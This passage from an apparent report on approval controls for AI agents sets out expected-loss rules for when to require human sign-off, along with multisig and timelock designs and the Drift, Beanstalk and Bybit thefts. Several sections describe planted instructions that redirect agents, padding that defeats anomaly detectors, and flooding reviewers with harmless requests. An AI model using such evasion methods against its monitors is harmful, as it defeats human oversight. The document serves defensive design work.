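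A familiar action on a new target causes the opposite error. Zavrak's graph network caught 21 of 57 attacks that changed only a call's arguments, for instance by replacing one file path with another. Such a change barely alters the text of the call. An exact lookup does better because it treats any unapproved path as new, even if it closely resembles an approved one.

But a lookup fails when the target is familiar and the reason for the action is wrong. In one of Sequeira and Iqbal's test cases, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted an instruction to e-mail a contact named Lily. Other users have good reasons to write to her, so a list of addresses must either let the attack through or block legitimate messages. *Agent-Sentry* stops the e-mail because the address came from an untrusted source and the user never asked for a message. However, it relies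 partly on the agent's report of where the address came from, which an attacker might influence.

Attackers can also make a bad action look normal. An attacker who adds a withdrawal address and goes unnoticed for seven days gets past Gemini's wait. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had learned to associate longer tool responses with normal sessions, so an attacker could evade them with padding. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence network's to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the padded text would still deceive an agent.

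Bad behaviour can become normal without an attacker if nothing is ever removed from the baseline. In *TraceAegis*, new runs can add relations between tools but can't remove old ones, so a faulty run that enters the training records stays part of normal behaviour until someone rebuilds the model. Microsoft gives administrators two options when an alert turns out to be harmless. "Confirm safe" stops the system from flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" clears the alert but lets the system flag similar activity in future. Dismissing is safer when an unusual action was justified only once.

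Some actions should need approval no matter how often the agent has done them. In *PegasusAI Studio*, the confirmation for workflow submissions stays on even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands, and the developers have not yet moved any kind of action to the "autopilot" level. The shop could likewise require approval for every mailing to more than 50 customers, since the tenth can expose as many addresses as the first.

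## Working out when an approval is worth its cost

If a reviewer earns $45 an hour and spends four minutes on a request, the approval costs $3, even when the answer is obvious. It is worth requiring only if it prevents more than $3 of losses on average. A deployer can estimate those losses for each kind of action, accounting for both the money at stake and the chance of undoing a mistake.

### An expected-loss rule

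Suppose a proposed action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and a wrong action costs $L$ if nobody corrects it. With probability $d$, someone notices the mistake within the undo window, while it is still possible to reverse the action. Reversing it recovers a share $s$ of the loss but costs $u$ in fees or work. The loss is then $L - sL + u$ if someone notices in time and $L$ if nobody does, so the average remaining loss is

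$$R = (1-d)L + d(L - sL + u) = L - d(sL - u).$$

An agent that acts alone causes an expected loss of $pR$. An approver who catches a share $a$ of the wrong actions reduces this to $p(1-a)R$, but each request costs $c$. Asking therefore pays when

$$p \times a \times R > c.$$

If $u$ is larger than $sL$, undoing the action would cost more than it recovers, so it isn't worth undoing and $R$ equals $L$. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) instead counts an action as reversible only if undoing it costs no more than a set budget, and suggests that the agent turn to a person if it costs more. Under the expected-loss rule, $R$ rises gradually as undoing becomes more expensive.

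A plain value limit is a special case of this rule. If every payment is irreversible and has the same $p$, $a$ and $c$, asking for approval is worth its cost for every payment above $c/(pa)$.

### Two payments

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent at an American retailer is about to place a $5,000 order for packaging, which the supplier will refund within 30 days, and send a $400 transfer that nobody can reverse. Each action has a 2% chance of being wrong. The approver catches half of all mistakes, and each approval request costs $3.

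| | Refundable order | Irrevocable transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the mistake stands ($L$) | $5,000 | $400 |
| Chance of noticing in time ($d$) | 95% | No undo window |
| Share of the loss recovered ($s$) | 100% | None |
| Cost of undoing ($u$) | $25 | None |
| Remaining loss ($R$) | $273.75 | $400 |
| Value of asking ($p \times a \times R$) | $2.74 | $4.00 |

With a $1,000 value limit, the agent would ask for approval of the wrong payment. Asking about the order would cost $3 and prevent only $2.74 of expected loss. The transfer would go through without approval, although asking about it would prevent $4.00 of expected loss for the same $3. Not asking loses only $1 per transfer on average, but a retailer that made 10,000 such transfers a year would be $10,000 worse off.

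The result for the order is close, however. With these values of $p$, $a$ and $c$, approval is worth its cost whenever the remaining loss exceeds $300. If the retailer noticed 94% of wrong orders in time instead of 95%, or if the supplier kept a $50 restocking fee, the order would need approval too. At 92%, it would need approval more than the transfer does. The 30-day right of return is therefore a good reason to let the agent order without approval, but only if someone reliably inspects deliveries within that time.

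Noticing more mistakes afterwards can be cheaper than asking beforehand. If the retailer notices only 90% of wrong orders in time, asking about each order saves $5.23 and costs $3, a net gain of $2.23. If, instead of asking, a weekly list of new orders sent to the warehouse raised that share to 95%, the expected loss would fall by $4.98 per order. The list is the better choice if it costs less than $2.75 per order.

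### Approvers who miss mistakes

The value of asking is proportional to the share of mistakes that the approver catches.

| Share of mistakes caught ($a$) | Value of asking about the order | Value of asking about the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.93 | $7.20 |
| 50% | $2.74 | $4.00 |
| 30% | $1.64 | $2.40 |
| 10% | $0.55 | $0.80 |

If an approval costs $3, an approver has to catch at least 55% of wrong orders, or 37.5% of wrong transfers, to be worth consulting. Below those rates, the retailer would save money by letting the agent pay without asking, even though more mistakes would go through. A deployer therefore needs a measured catch rate for whoever will approve the payments.

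*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking data that software has read from documents. If the software is right with probability $q$ and an error probability of $r_H$ remains after review, then review pays only if

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

For the transfer, $c/L$ is 0.75%, so the approver has to cut the error rate from 2% to below 1.25%. An approver who introduces new errors could raise the rate above 2%.

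An approver can also reject a correct action. Suppose the approver wrongly rejects one correct transfer in 20, and each of these mistakes costs $25 in late fees and extra work. That raises the average cost of asking by about $1.23, to $4.23. Asking about the transfer now costs more than the $4.00 it is worth.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases reviewed. They tested this on a classifier that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. They calculated that the reviewer would need to be right about 93% of the time to break even, and in the test the break-even point was between 90% and 95%. It would be higher for an agent that is right 98% of the time. But accuracy counts every error equally, and a less accurate approver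 can still save money if wrongly rejecting a payment costs much less than making a wrong one.

If an approver can't stop the action, $a$ is zero. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (2026) shows that checking does not reduce the expected loss of an action that will go ahead whatever the check finds. So $a$ is zero for approvals that arrive after the agent has paid, and for warnings that the program running the agent records but ignores. Either may still help someone undo the action, in which case its value comes from a higher $d$.

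### The price of a question

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) works through a similar choice for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can try the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, no help 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80% the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point depends heavily on the price of the question:

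| Cost of asking | Robot should ask if its diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

Each approval takes the reviewer's time and can also make the reviewer less reliable on later requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when all 125 actions in the set were sent for review, and 42% got through when 64% of the actions were sent. Both figures are high because the set consists mostly of hard cases and the program that chose what to send was weak. Turan assumed the decline in reliability instead of measuring it in people, and that assumption guarantees that adding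 requests eventually does harm.

If the assumption is roughly right, $c$ is larger than the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a tired reviewer still has 20 transfers like the $400 one to check that day. One more request before them lowers the catch rate for each by two percentage points, which adds $20 \times 0.02 \times \$8 = \$3.20$ in expected losses, more than the $3 for the reviewer's time.

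An attacker can also exploit this by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26% blocked it every time until there were about 100 harmless actions before it.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The probability $p$ can be the hardest number to estimate, because the rule often depends on small differences between small probabilities. Asking is worthwhile for the transfer if $p$ is above 1.5%, and for the order if it is above about 2.2%. If the retailer has records of 500 similar payments and 10 were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. That range includes both thresholds, so the retailer cannot tell from the records whether asking is worthwhile in either case.

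Yu and colleagues' river test had a similar difficulty. They built a separate model to estimate when the classifier was wrong, and it ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. Yet decisions based on the model cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for decisions based on the classifier's confidence, where one unit is the price of a review. A missed warm day cost 100 units, so review was worthwhile once the risk of missing one reached 1%, and the model had to estimate risks that small from 1,195 examples.

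A deployer can use the rule with rough numbers if every value in the plausible range gives the same answer. For an irrevocable transfer of $40,000, asking for approval is worthwhile even if only one in 6,000 such transfers is wrong. If an edit to a private note can be undone with only a few cents of remaining loss, asking wouldn't be worthwhile even if every edit were wrong. The answer is uncertain when the estimates are near the break-even point, but if the true numbers are near it too, a wrong choice loses little money on average.

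### The value of keeping a choice open

New information can also arrive without an approver. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions with uncertain environmental costs. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) retells its example of a redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to logging. Logging the forest now rules out preserving it later. If the authorities expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, called option value, because it keeps both choices open. The OECD describes option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

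Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics for two periods. In a simplified form, let $X$ be the gain from acting in the second period, with a gain of zero from not acting. Someone who will learn $X$ before deciding acts only if it is positive, so they can expect $E[\max(X,0)]$. Someone who must choose on the average alone can expect $\max(E[X],0)$. The option value is the difference:

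$$OV = E[\max(X, 0)] - \max(E[X], 0) \ge 0.$$

The value of information can't be negative, because a person who knows more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose the $400 transfer pays an invoice and earns a $10 discount, and there is a 2% chance that the bank details are wrong. Paying today is worth doing on average, with an expected gain of $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 400 = \$1.80$. If the supplier will confirm its details tomorrow and the discount still applies then, the agent can wait and pay only if the details are right. That raises the expected gain to $9.80, so the option value of waiting is the $8.00 difference.

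A perfect approver would also save $8.00 on this transfer, because $pR$ is $0.02 \times \$400$. Both figures come from stopping the same mistakes, so a deployer who adds an option value to the value of an approval that supplies the same information counts the same savings twice.

Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If nobody contacts the supplier, holding the transfer overnight only makes it late. A refundable order keeps the choice open without delay. The packaging arrives on time, and the retailer still has 30 days to find out whether it is the wrong size.

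### When waiting is irreversible too

Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can get the time back. If an oil project starts five years late, people don't get the oil when they otherwise would have. He also argues that permanence alone is a poor reason for caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. The expected-loss rule accounts for this second point, because an irreversible action with a small $L$ also has a small $R$.

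The first point is harder to deal with, because both choices may have irreversible effects. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects. A power company that installs pollution filters can't get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But pollution that stays in the air for decades is a reason to act early. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that when both effects are present, uncertainty can justify either more or less pollution at the start.

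A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, makes a practical version of this objection. It argues that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes eliminates the opportunity. In the invoice example, if the discount falls from $10 to $1 overnight, waiting has an expected gain of only $0.98, so paying today, worth $1.80, is better.

In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for decisions in which information improves while opportunities expire. If the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the greatest possible loss from delay, a decision maker can safely put off every choice that will still be available later. They also simulated a business that can order stock before or after a demand forecast improves. The business lost nothing by postponing orders from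 its flexible supplier as long as late orders cost no extra. Once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit, ordering early was sometimes better.

For an agent, the expected loss from waiting, $w$, belongs on the cost side of the rule, so that asking pays when

$$p \times a \times R > c + w.$$

Suppose an agent finds that someone has stolen an employee's password and proposes to lock the account. If the lock was a mistake, the employee would lose an hour of work, and an administrator could lift it in a minute. While the request waits for approval, the thief can copy customer data that nobody can get back. Here $R$ is small and $w$ is large, so the agent should lock the account and then notify someone. Many approval systems treat an unanswered request as a refusal, which in this case could allow irreversible harm.

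### Testing the idea in a simulation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated a policy that resembles the expected-loss rule but chooses among several checks. For each tool call, CASEL estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the call is wrong and its consequence $\hat{c}$, a score from 0 to 1. It then chooses the option $m$ with the lowest total

$$J(m) = \gamma_m\, \hat{p}\,\hat{c} + \lambda k(m) + \mu q(m).$$

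Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that remains after the check, $k$ is the computation it uses, and $q$ is the burden it places on people. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ convert $k$ and $q$ into the same unit as the harm. In the main test, CASEL could run a call directly ($\gamma = 1$), verify it (0.42), try it in an isolated copy of the system called a sandbox (0.15), or send it to a person for approval (0.04).

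In CASEL, an action's reversibility class determines which checks are available. Unlike the expected-loss rule, CASEL does not lower a call's expected harm when someone could undo it later. In the simulation, only reversible changes could go to the sandbox, and only irreversible actions with a consequence score of at least 0.55 could go to a person.

The simulation had 20 runs, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. A task counted as harmful if at least one wrong action in it had a true consequence of 0.45 or more. Without checks, 32.8% of tasks were harmful. The table compares methods that used the same amount of computing for their checks.

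| How the method chose what to check | Harmful tasks | Tasks with no errors | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 14.75% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a cumulative budget | 11.82% | 45.8% | 4.3% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 46.6% | 0% |

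Ranking actions by consequence as well as probability of error cut the share of harmful tasks by at least half compared with ranking by probability alone. CASEL's more complicated formula needed about 30% fewer approvals than simply multiplying probability by consequence, but was otherwise no better. The simple method used about 0.8 more approvals per task and prevented 1.2 more harmful tasks per hundred, or roughly 65 extra approvals for each harmful task prevented. At $3 per approval, preventing one harmful task would cost about $195, which would be cheap if the harm were a deleted database but expensive if it were a delayed parcel.

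Zhang and colleagues assumed values for the effectiveness of every check, including that a human approval removes 96% of errors. That figure favours any method that sends more actions to people. When they halved the effectiveness of all the checks, CASEL's rate of harmful tasks rose to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the ranking by probability of error. This reduced CASEL's lead from almost eight percentage points to about three.

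They also conclude that most of CASEL's gain comes from matching the check to the action's reversibility, because the rate rose to 15.53% without this matching. But that version could only verify actions, so it also lacked the two strongest checks, the sandbox and human approval. Its poor result may only mean that weaker checks catch fewer errors. A test of reversibility itself would have to keep all the checks and hide only which actions can be undone.

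### Why the cumulative budget failed

The budget in Zhang and colleagues' test resembles the irreversibility budget that Sahoo proposed for military agents. The test budget added up the estimated risk of every unchecked action in a task and required a check for any action that would have taken the total past 0.08. By the end of a long task, the budget was often used up, so the system checked even low-risk actions. Because every method had the same computing allowance, this left fewer checks for dangerous actions earlier in the task, and the share of actions sent to a person fell by half.

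The running total was also too low. The true risk was higher than the estimate in 54% of the actions that ran directly. The total also left out errors that checks missed, which caused about half of the remaining harm.

A budget did much better in a different simulation. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of losses in a trading day. When an alert about rising prices prompted them all to buy at once, every order stayed within its own limit, but together the orders exceeded the company's tolerance by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget kept losses to about half of what the company could tolerate, but it refused most of the orders that the alert had set off.

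The budget that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested charged each order for the loss likely to remain after any recovery, much like $R$. The charge was a cautious 52% of the order's value, although the average loss was 25%. All the agents shared the budget, and it refused orders outright, so it did not require taking checks away from other actions.

The expected-loss rule can't replace such a cap, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A small retailer might survive losing $10,000 but not $1 million. It could use the rule to decide which payments to check, and a shared budget to limit what all its agents together can lose in a day. That limit still depends on accurate estimates. If someone has labelled a final sale as refundable, the budget will understate the possible loss, and real losses can exceed the cap.

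## Delays and multiple signatures for what cannot be undone

A shared budget limits the total cost of many orders, but a single approved transaction can empty a blockchain treasury, the pool of cryptocurrency that a company or online project holds. A confirmed transfer is final. The money often sits in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain exactly as written, so anyone who can change the program can usually take the money.

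Treasury operators therefore put most of their checks before an action takes effect. A multisig requires a set number of its key holders to sign. A timelock delays an approved action for a fixed period, during which someone can cancel it.

### From proposal to execution in a multisig

Safe makes a widely used multisig wallet for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each wallet stores a list of owners and a threshold, the number of owners who must approve a transaction. A payment goes through four steps:

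1. One owner proposes the transaction by entering the recipient, the amount and any instructions for another smart contract, and signs it. A web service then shows it to the other owners.
2. The other owners inspect it. *Multisig SOP*, a set of operating rules for signers, tells them to ask whether they understand what the transaction does, whether they know every address in it, and whether the coordinator confirmed it on a trusted channel. They have 48 hours to respond, or 24 in an emergency.
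3. Owners who agree sign with their own keys.
4. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can send the transaction to the network. The wallet computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the transaction's contents. It executes the transaction only if enough current owners have validly signed that hash.

Changing the recipient or the amount after signing changes the hash, so the old signatures no longer work. A deployer can tie approvals to a tool call's arguments in the same way.

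Owners can also enable modules, which are programs that move money from the wallet without any signatures. Enabling one therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as a large payment.

### Waiting in a timelock

OpenZeppelin publishes timelock code that many blockchain projects use. A proposer schedules an action, and an executor can run it once a minimum delay has passed. OpenZeppelin explains that a canceller can remove the action from the queue at any time before it runs. Any change to the minimum delay must itself be scheduled through the timelock, so a thief can't switch off the wait at once, as with the exchanges' holds on new addresses.

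An administrator can appoint proposers and executors. Giving an outside account the administrator role is convenient during setup, but OpenZeppelin's *How to manage roles of a TimelockController* advises that the account give up the role promptly.

Compound, a lending service, combines a timelock with a vote. A proposed change to its code or settings goes through a two-day review and a three-day vote. If it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes, anyone can put it in the timelock, and anyone can execute it two days later. The process takes at least a week. According to cursedid0l's *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock*, the timelock delay can be set from 2 to 30 days, and an approved change lapses if nobody executes it within 14 days after the delay ends.

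Normally, only the person who proposed a change can cancel it, but others can if the proposer's voting power has fallen below the 25,000 votes needed to make a proposal. A user who spots a harmful change in the queue therefore usually can't stop it, but has two days to withdraw their money.

That suits users who distrust the people running a service. Cuesta Cañada (2026) points out in *Timelock Guard* that it is less useful against a thief who has obtained valid signatures. He describes a timelock that Optimism, a blockchain network, built for Safe wallets. The owners sign as usual, and the transaction then waits in a queue that shows its full contents. Older timelocks store only a hash, and monitoring programs can miss the notice that a transaction has been queued.

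### Quick to stop, slow to change

In many of these systems, stopping something takes fewer people and less time than changing it.

| System | Quick way to stop | Slower way to change |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | A "Pause Guardian" turns off any of four functions | Review, vote and timelock, at least a week |
| Optimism's timelock | One owner cancels a queued transaction | Full number of signatures, then the wait |
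| Beanstalk, under its later rules | An outside monitoring company removes most functions | A vote of one to seven days, then five of nine signatures |

A mistaken code change can lose everything a service holds, whereas a mistaken pause interrupts the service. Pausing can still do harm, so Compound limits the guardian who has that power. The guardian can't turn a function back on, and can never prevent users from repaying loans or withdrawing money.

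Cancelling is open to abuse as well. If one signature were always enough, a thief with one stolen key could block every transaction indefinitely. Optimism's timelock therefore requires one more signature after each consecutive cancellation and goes back to one when a transaction succeeds. For a wallet with $n$ owners that needs $k$ signatures, the requirement stops rising at

$$\min(k,\; n-k+1).$$

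The second term is the number of owners who can block everything by refusing to sign. With five of seven signatures required, any three owners can do that, so the requirement never exceeds three.

Delays can also vary with the kind of change. At IPOR, which runs investment vaults, the owner role must give 14 days' notice. IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays* gives the example of an operator who types a fee of 50% instead of 5%. Someone can catch the mistake while the change waits in the queue.

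### Allowances and approved destinations

These systems also set limits by amount, mostly for routine payments. A Safe wallet's owners can enable a module that lets one address spend an allowance, such as a fixed sum per day, without further signatures. An agent could pay small bills this way, while larger payments wait for people to sign. Treasuries also keep lists of approved destinations, and cryptocurrency exchanges wait some days before activating new entries on such lists.

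Limits do not protect against an attacker who can remove them. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had withdrawal limits that would have slowed the theft it suffered in April 2026. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attacker tricked two of five signers into approving a transfer of administrative control, used that control to relax the limits, and emptied the platform in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

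Drift had no timelock, and the signed approvals never expired, so the attacker could hold them and choose when to use them. A change to the signing group's members in late March voided the approvals collected until then, but within days the attacker had tricked enough signers again. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the loss at $295 million and makes timelocks for sensitive operations a condition of reopening. The equivalent precaution for an agent is to require a slower check for changes to its limits than for the actions those limits control.

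### Beanstalk: the wait came before the vote

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar and let its investors vote on changes to its code. According to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bean*, an emergency route allowed a change one day after someone proposed it, if 67% of the voting power agreed. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that on 17 April 2022 an attacker used this route to steal about $77 million of users' assets.

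The attacker submitted a proposal and let the day pass. They then borrowed more than a billion dollars through a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. In that one transaction they acquired a supermajority, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the emergency function measured voting power at that instant, so votes that existed for a single transaction counted in full.

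The emergency route had both a delay and a high threshold. But during the delay the proposal lacked the votes to pass, and once it had them, nobody had time to react. The development team paused the system after an alert, too late to save the money.

Compound's order of steps prevents this attack. It records voting power before the vote opens, so a loan repaid within one transaction adds no votes, and it starts the final two-day wait only after the vote. An approval system for agents should likewise start the wait at the last approval. If an agent drafts a request on Monday and a manager approves it on Friday, the wait should start on Friday, because nobody could have had notice of an approved action before then.

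Beanstalk's replacement system, described in Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), required five of seven signers to carry out each decision, based on a vote that counted holdings at the time of the proposal. The signers were to check the code during the vote and could refuse to act if a flash loan had distorted the result. They were to execute approved changes as soon as possible, so there was still no wait after the vote.

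The signers could pause the system or install an urgent fix without a vote, but had to notify the public and report afterwards. Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, a later version with nine signers, limits emergencies to bugs and security vulnerabilities and prohibits emergency action for economic reasons. Without such a definition, people in a hurry can call almost anything an emergency.

### Bybit: three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

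On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion through a transaction that had all three required signatures. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer out of the exchange's offline storage.

The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit's signers used, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), when a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered website sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature. It then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

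The transaction they signed had an amount of zero. It called a function named "transfer" in a smart contract that the attackers had written, but the function moved no money. It replaced the address of the wallet's program with that of the attackers' program, which let the attackers take everything.

A value limit would have let the transaction through, because its stated value was zero. A list of approved destinations would have stopped it, because Bybit had no reason to call that contract. The type of call was a weaker warning, since Bybit had made a legitimate call of that type in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft.

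The signers' own wallets could have revealed the change, but only to someone who could read it. Rivas and colleagues, who did not see the signers' screens, reproduced the two requests and found that each consisted largely of codes that a person could easily confuse. Bybit (2025) says outside investigators found no compromise of its systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation says reviewers found no flaw in the wallet's smart contracts. Both statements can be true despite the theft, because the wallet correctly verified three signatures on a transaction that the signers had not understood.

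Cuesta Cañada argues that a timelock could likely have prevented the loss. The delay would have exposed the real transaction, but only to someone who read the queue with a tool other than the compromised website. Drift's new rules call for a similar check before signing, on dedicated devices and outside the main signing interface.

People who approve an agent's calls can be misled if they see only the agent's summary. A message that reads "remove 12 duplicate accounts" can accompany a command that deletes 12,000. The approval screen should show the call's arguments and the number of affected accounts, which a separate program should count from the database.

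### When signers are not independent

Suppose each signer mistakenly approves 20% of dangerous actions. If three signers must all approve and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous action passes only when all three miss it, which happens $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of the time. The figures for other arrangements assume that all the key holders see the request and that a refusal does not block it.

| Signatures required | Dangerous actions passed if mistakes are unrelated | If all signers make the same mistakes |
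|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 20% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 20% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 20% |
| Two of five | 26.3% | 20% |

Spare key holders make it easier to get a signature when someone is on holiday, but they also give an attacker more people to deceive. Drift required two of five signatures. With a miss rate this high, that arrangement is worse than a single approver, though it still protects against the theft of one key.

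The last column is close to what happened at Bybit, where all the signers relied on one website. In practice, signers share only some of their mistakes. If they all respond alike to half of the dangerous actions and independently to the rest, a three-of-three arrangement lets through $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 0.8\% = 10.4\%$ of them. A fourth signer of the same kind would barely lower that share.

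Copies of one AI model are about the least independent signers possible. Because they share the same training, they tend to misread a request in the same way, and text an attacker writes to deceive one copy will probably deceive the others. Random variation may make one copy object occasionally, but three approvals are mostly evidence that the model is consistent. Giving the copies different names or job titles makes them little more independent.

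A different model is a better second signer, but it can make the same mistake if it reads the same false summary. It needs its own access to the facts, such as permission to query the database. The signers' keys must also be separate, because anyone who takes over a program that holds three reviewers' credentials can sign three times. Beanstalk, which required five of nine signatures, dealt with a similar problem among people by barring its development team from holding a majority of the keys.

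### Deleting customers in stages

Suppose the owner of the coffee-grinder shop asks the agent to remove customers who haven't ordered for five years. The agent finds 3,100 records but doesn't detect that 900 of them came from an older system that left the order date blank. Many of those 900 customers still buy from the shop.

The shop could make this deletion reversible for five weeks by borrowing from both controls:

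| Day | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proposes the deletion, with a reason | The agent |
| 0 | Counts the records and saves a fixed list of customer numbers | A separate program |
| By day 2 | Inspect the list and sign it | The owner and the head of support |
| 2 | Hides the records and sends a notice | The program |
| 2 to 37 | Restore individual records or cancel the whole deletion | Anyone who received the notice |
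| 37 | Removes recently active customers from the list and erases the rest | The program |

The signers approve a fixed list because a condition such as "no order in five years" could match different people by day 37. They should also see a sample of the records. A sample of 20 would contain about six from the old system, and a signer might ask why their dates are blank.

Hiding the records on day 2 is a soft delete. The program marks them as deleted, which removes them from searches and mailings, but keeps the data. This reveals mistakes while the shop can still fix them, just as AWS disables an encryption key during the waiting period before deleting it. When a regular customer can't log in, support can restore the account in a minute. If the records stayed in normal use until day 37, the first complaint would come after the data was gone. The soft delete inconveniences up to 900 people,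 so the shop might try it on a hundred records first.

The notice has to reach people who would recognize a mistake, such as the accountant and the warehouse manager, at addresses the agent doesn't manage. It should state how many items will be erased, why, when, and how to cancel. The wait lasts 35 days so that every monthly job, such as invoicing, runs at least once before the data is erased.

In the expected-loss rule, these steps raise $d$, the chance that someone notices a mistake in time. If wrongly erasing the 900 records would cost €20,000 and restoring them from the soft delete costs €50, an 80% chance of noticing reduces the average loss from a mistaken deletion to

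$$20{,}000 - 0.8 \times (20{,}000 - 50) = €4{,}040.$$

If nobody reads the notice and no customer complains, $d$ is zero and the wait only postpones the loss. The program could therefore hold the erasure until at least one recipient confirms reading the notice.

Any one recipient can cancel, because a needless cancellation usually means only that the process has to be repeated. The agent can cancel too, but its credentials must not let it sign, shorten the wait or erase anything. Only the deletion program has permission to erase, and changing the length of the wait requires the same two signatures and 35-day wait. If the same deletion is cancelled twice, the owner should find out why before anyone proposes it again.

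Customers' requests to erase their own data need a separate process. EU law generally gives the shop a month to act on them, so a 35-day wait would be too long, and a colleague shouldn't be able to cancel a request without a legal reason.

In an emergency, one person or a monitoring program can freeze all pending erasures, but restarting them takes both signers. No single person or program can make an erasure happen sooner. If an agent reports that customer records are exposed on a public page and proposes erasing them immediately, the shop can take the page offline instead, which stops the exposure just as quickly and can be reversed. If a legal order requires early erasure, the owner and someone outside the support team should both sign, and the owner should write a short report afterwards.

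### Why a delay cannot recall disclosed data

Delayed deletion works because the data can still be restored during the delay, but disclosure has no such recovery period. If the agent e-mails the list of 3,100 customers to an outsider, a notice and a 35-day wait afterwards achieve nothing, because the recipient can read and copy the list within a minute.

Stolen money is sometimes easier to stop than disclosed data, because money can't be spent while its transfer is held up, but freezing one copy of a customer list does nothing about the others. After the Drift theft, a service that moves assets between blockchains held up two of the attacker's transfers for months, and another company froze about $3.4 million. The attacker kept roughly $293 million elsewhere.

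A soft delete can make disclosure more likely because the hidden records stay in the database, where a thief could find them. During the wait, the shop should restrict access to these records so that support staff can restore an account, but neither they nor the agent can export the whole list.

For outgoing data, the wait has to come before sending. The shop could hold every message to more than 50 customers for an hour and notify the head of support, while ordinary replies go out immediately. It could send large files as login-protected links instead of attachments. If someone notices a wrong address before the recipient opens the link, the shop can withdraw access and check its log to see whether anyone has already downloaded the file.

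## How well models judge the consequences of their own actions

The coffee-grinder shop's deletion plan requires two signatures and a five-week wait, which is far too much for deleting an empty folder. A deployer could keep such plans for the deletions that need them if the agent could reliably identify those deletions. Its ability to do so depends partly on the information it has.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder of old customer exports, and the call contains only the folder's path. A program can compare the path with the log of approved calls to see whether the action is new, but the agent often can't, because it may have no record of earlier sessions.

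The path also doesn't show whether last night's backup included the folder, which scheduled jobs still use it, or whether an outsider has already downloaded a file from it. The agent could look up some of this if it had read access to the backup system and thought to check. Some of it may not be recorded anywhere.

A model can therefore lack a fact, misjudge a fact it has, or judge correctly and still act badly, and better records help only with the first of these problems.

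### Labelling actions as reversible

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) tested how well models can label the reversibility of actions, using recordings of people operating phone apps. Annotators chose among five labels, from "instantly reversible" to irreversible without outside help. One label covers actions that get harder to undo in stages, such as an order that the buyer can cancel before it ships but has to return afterwards. Five models from 2024, each with up to three kinds of prompt, chose the right label 47% to 67% of the time.

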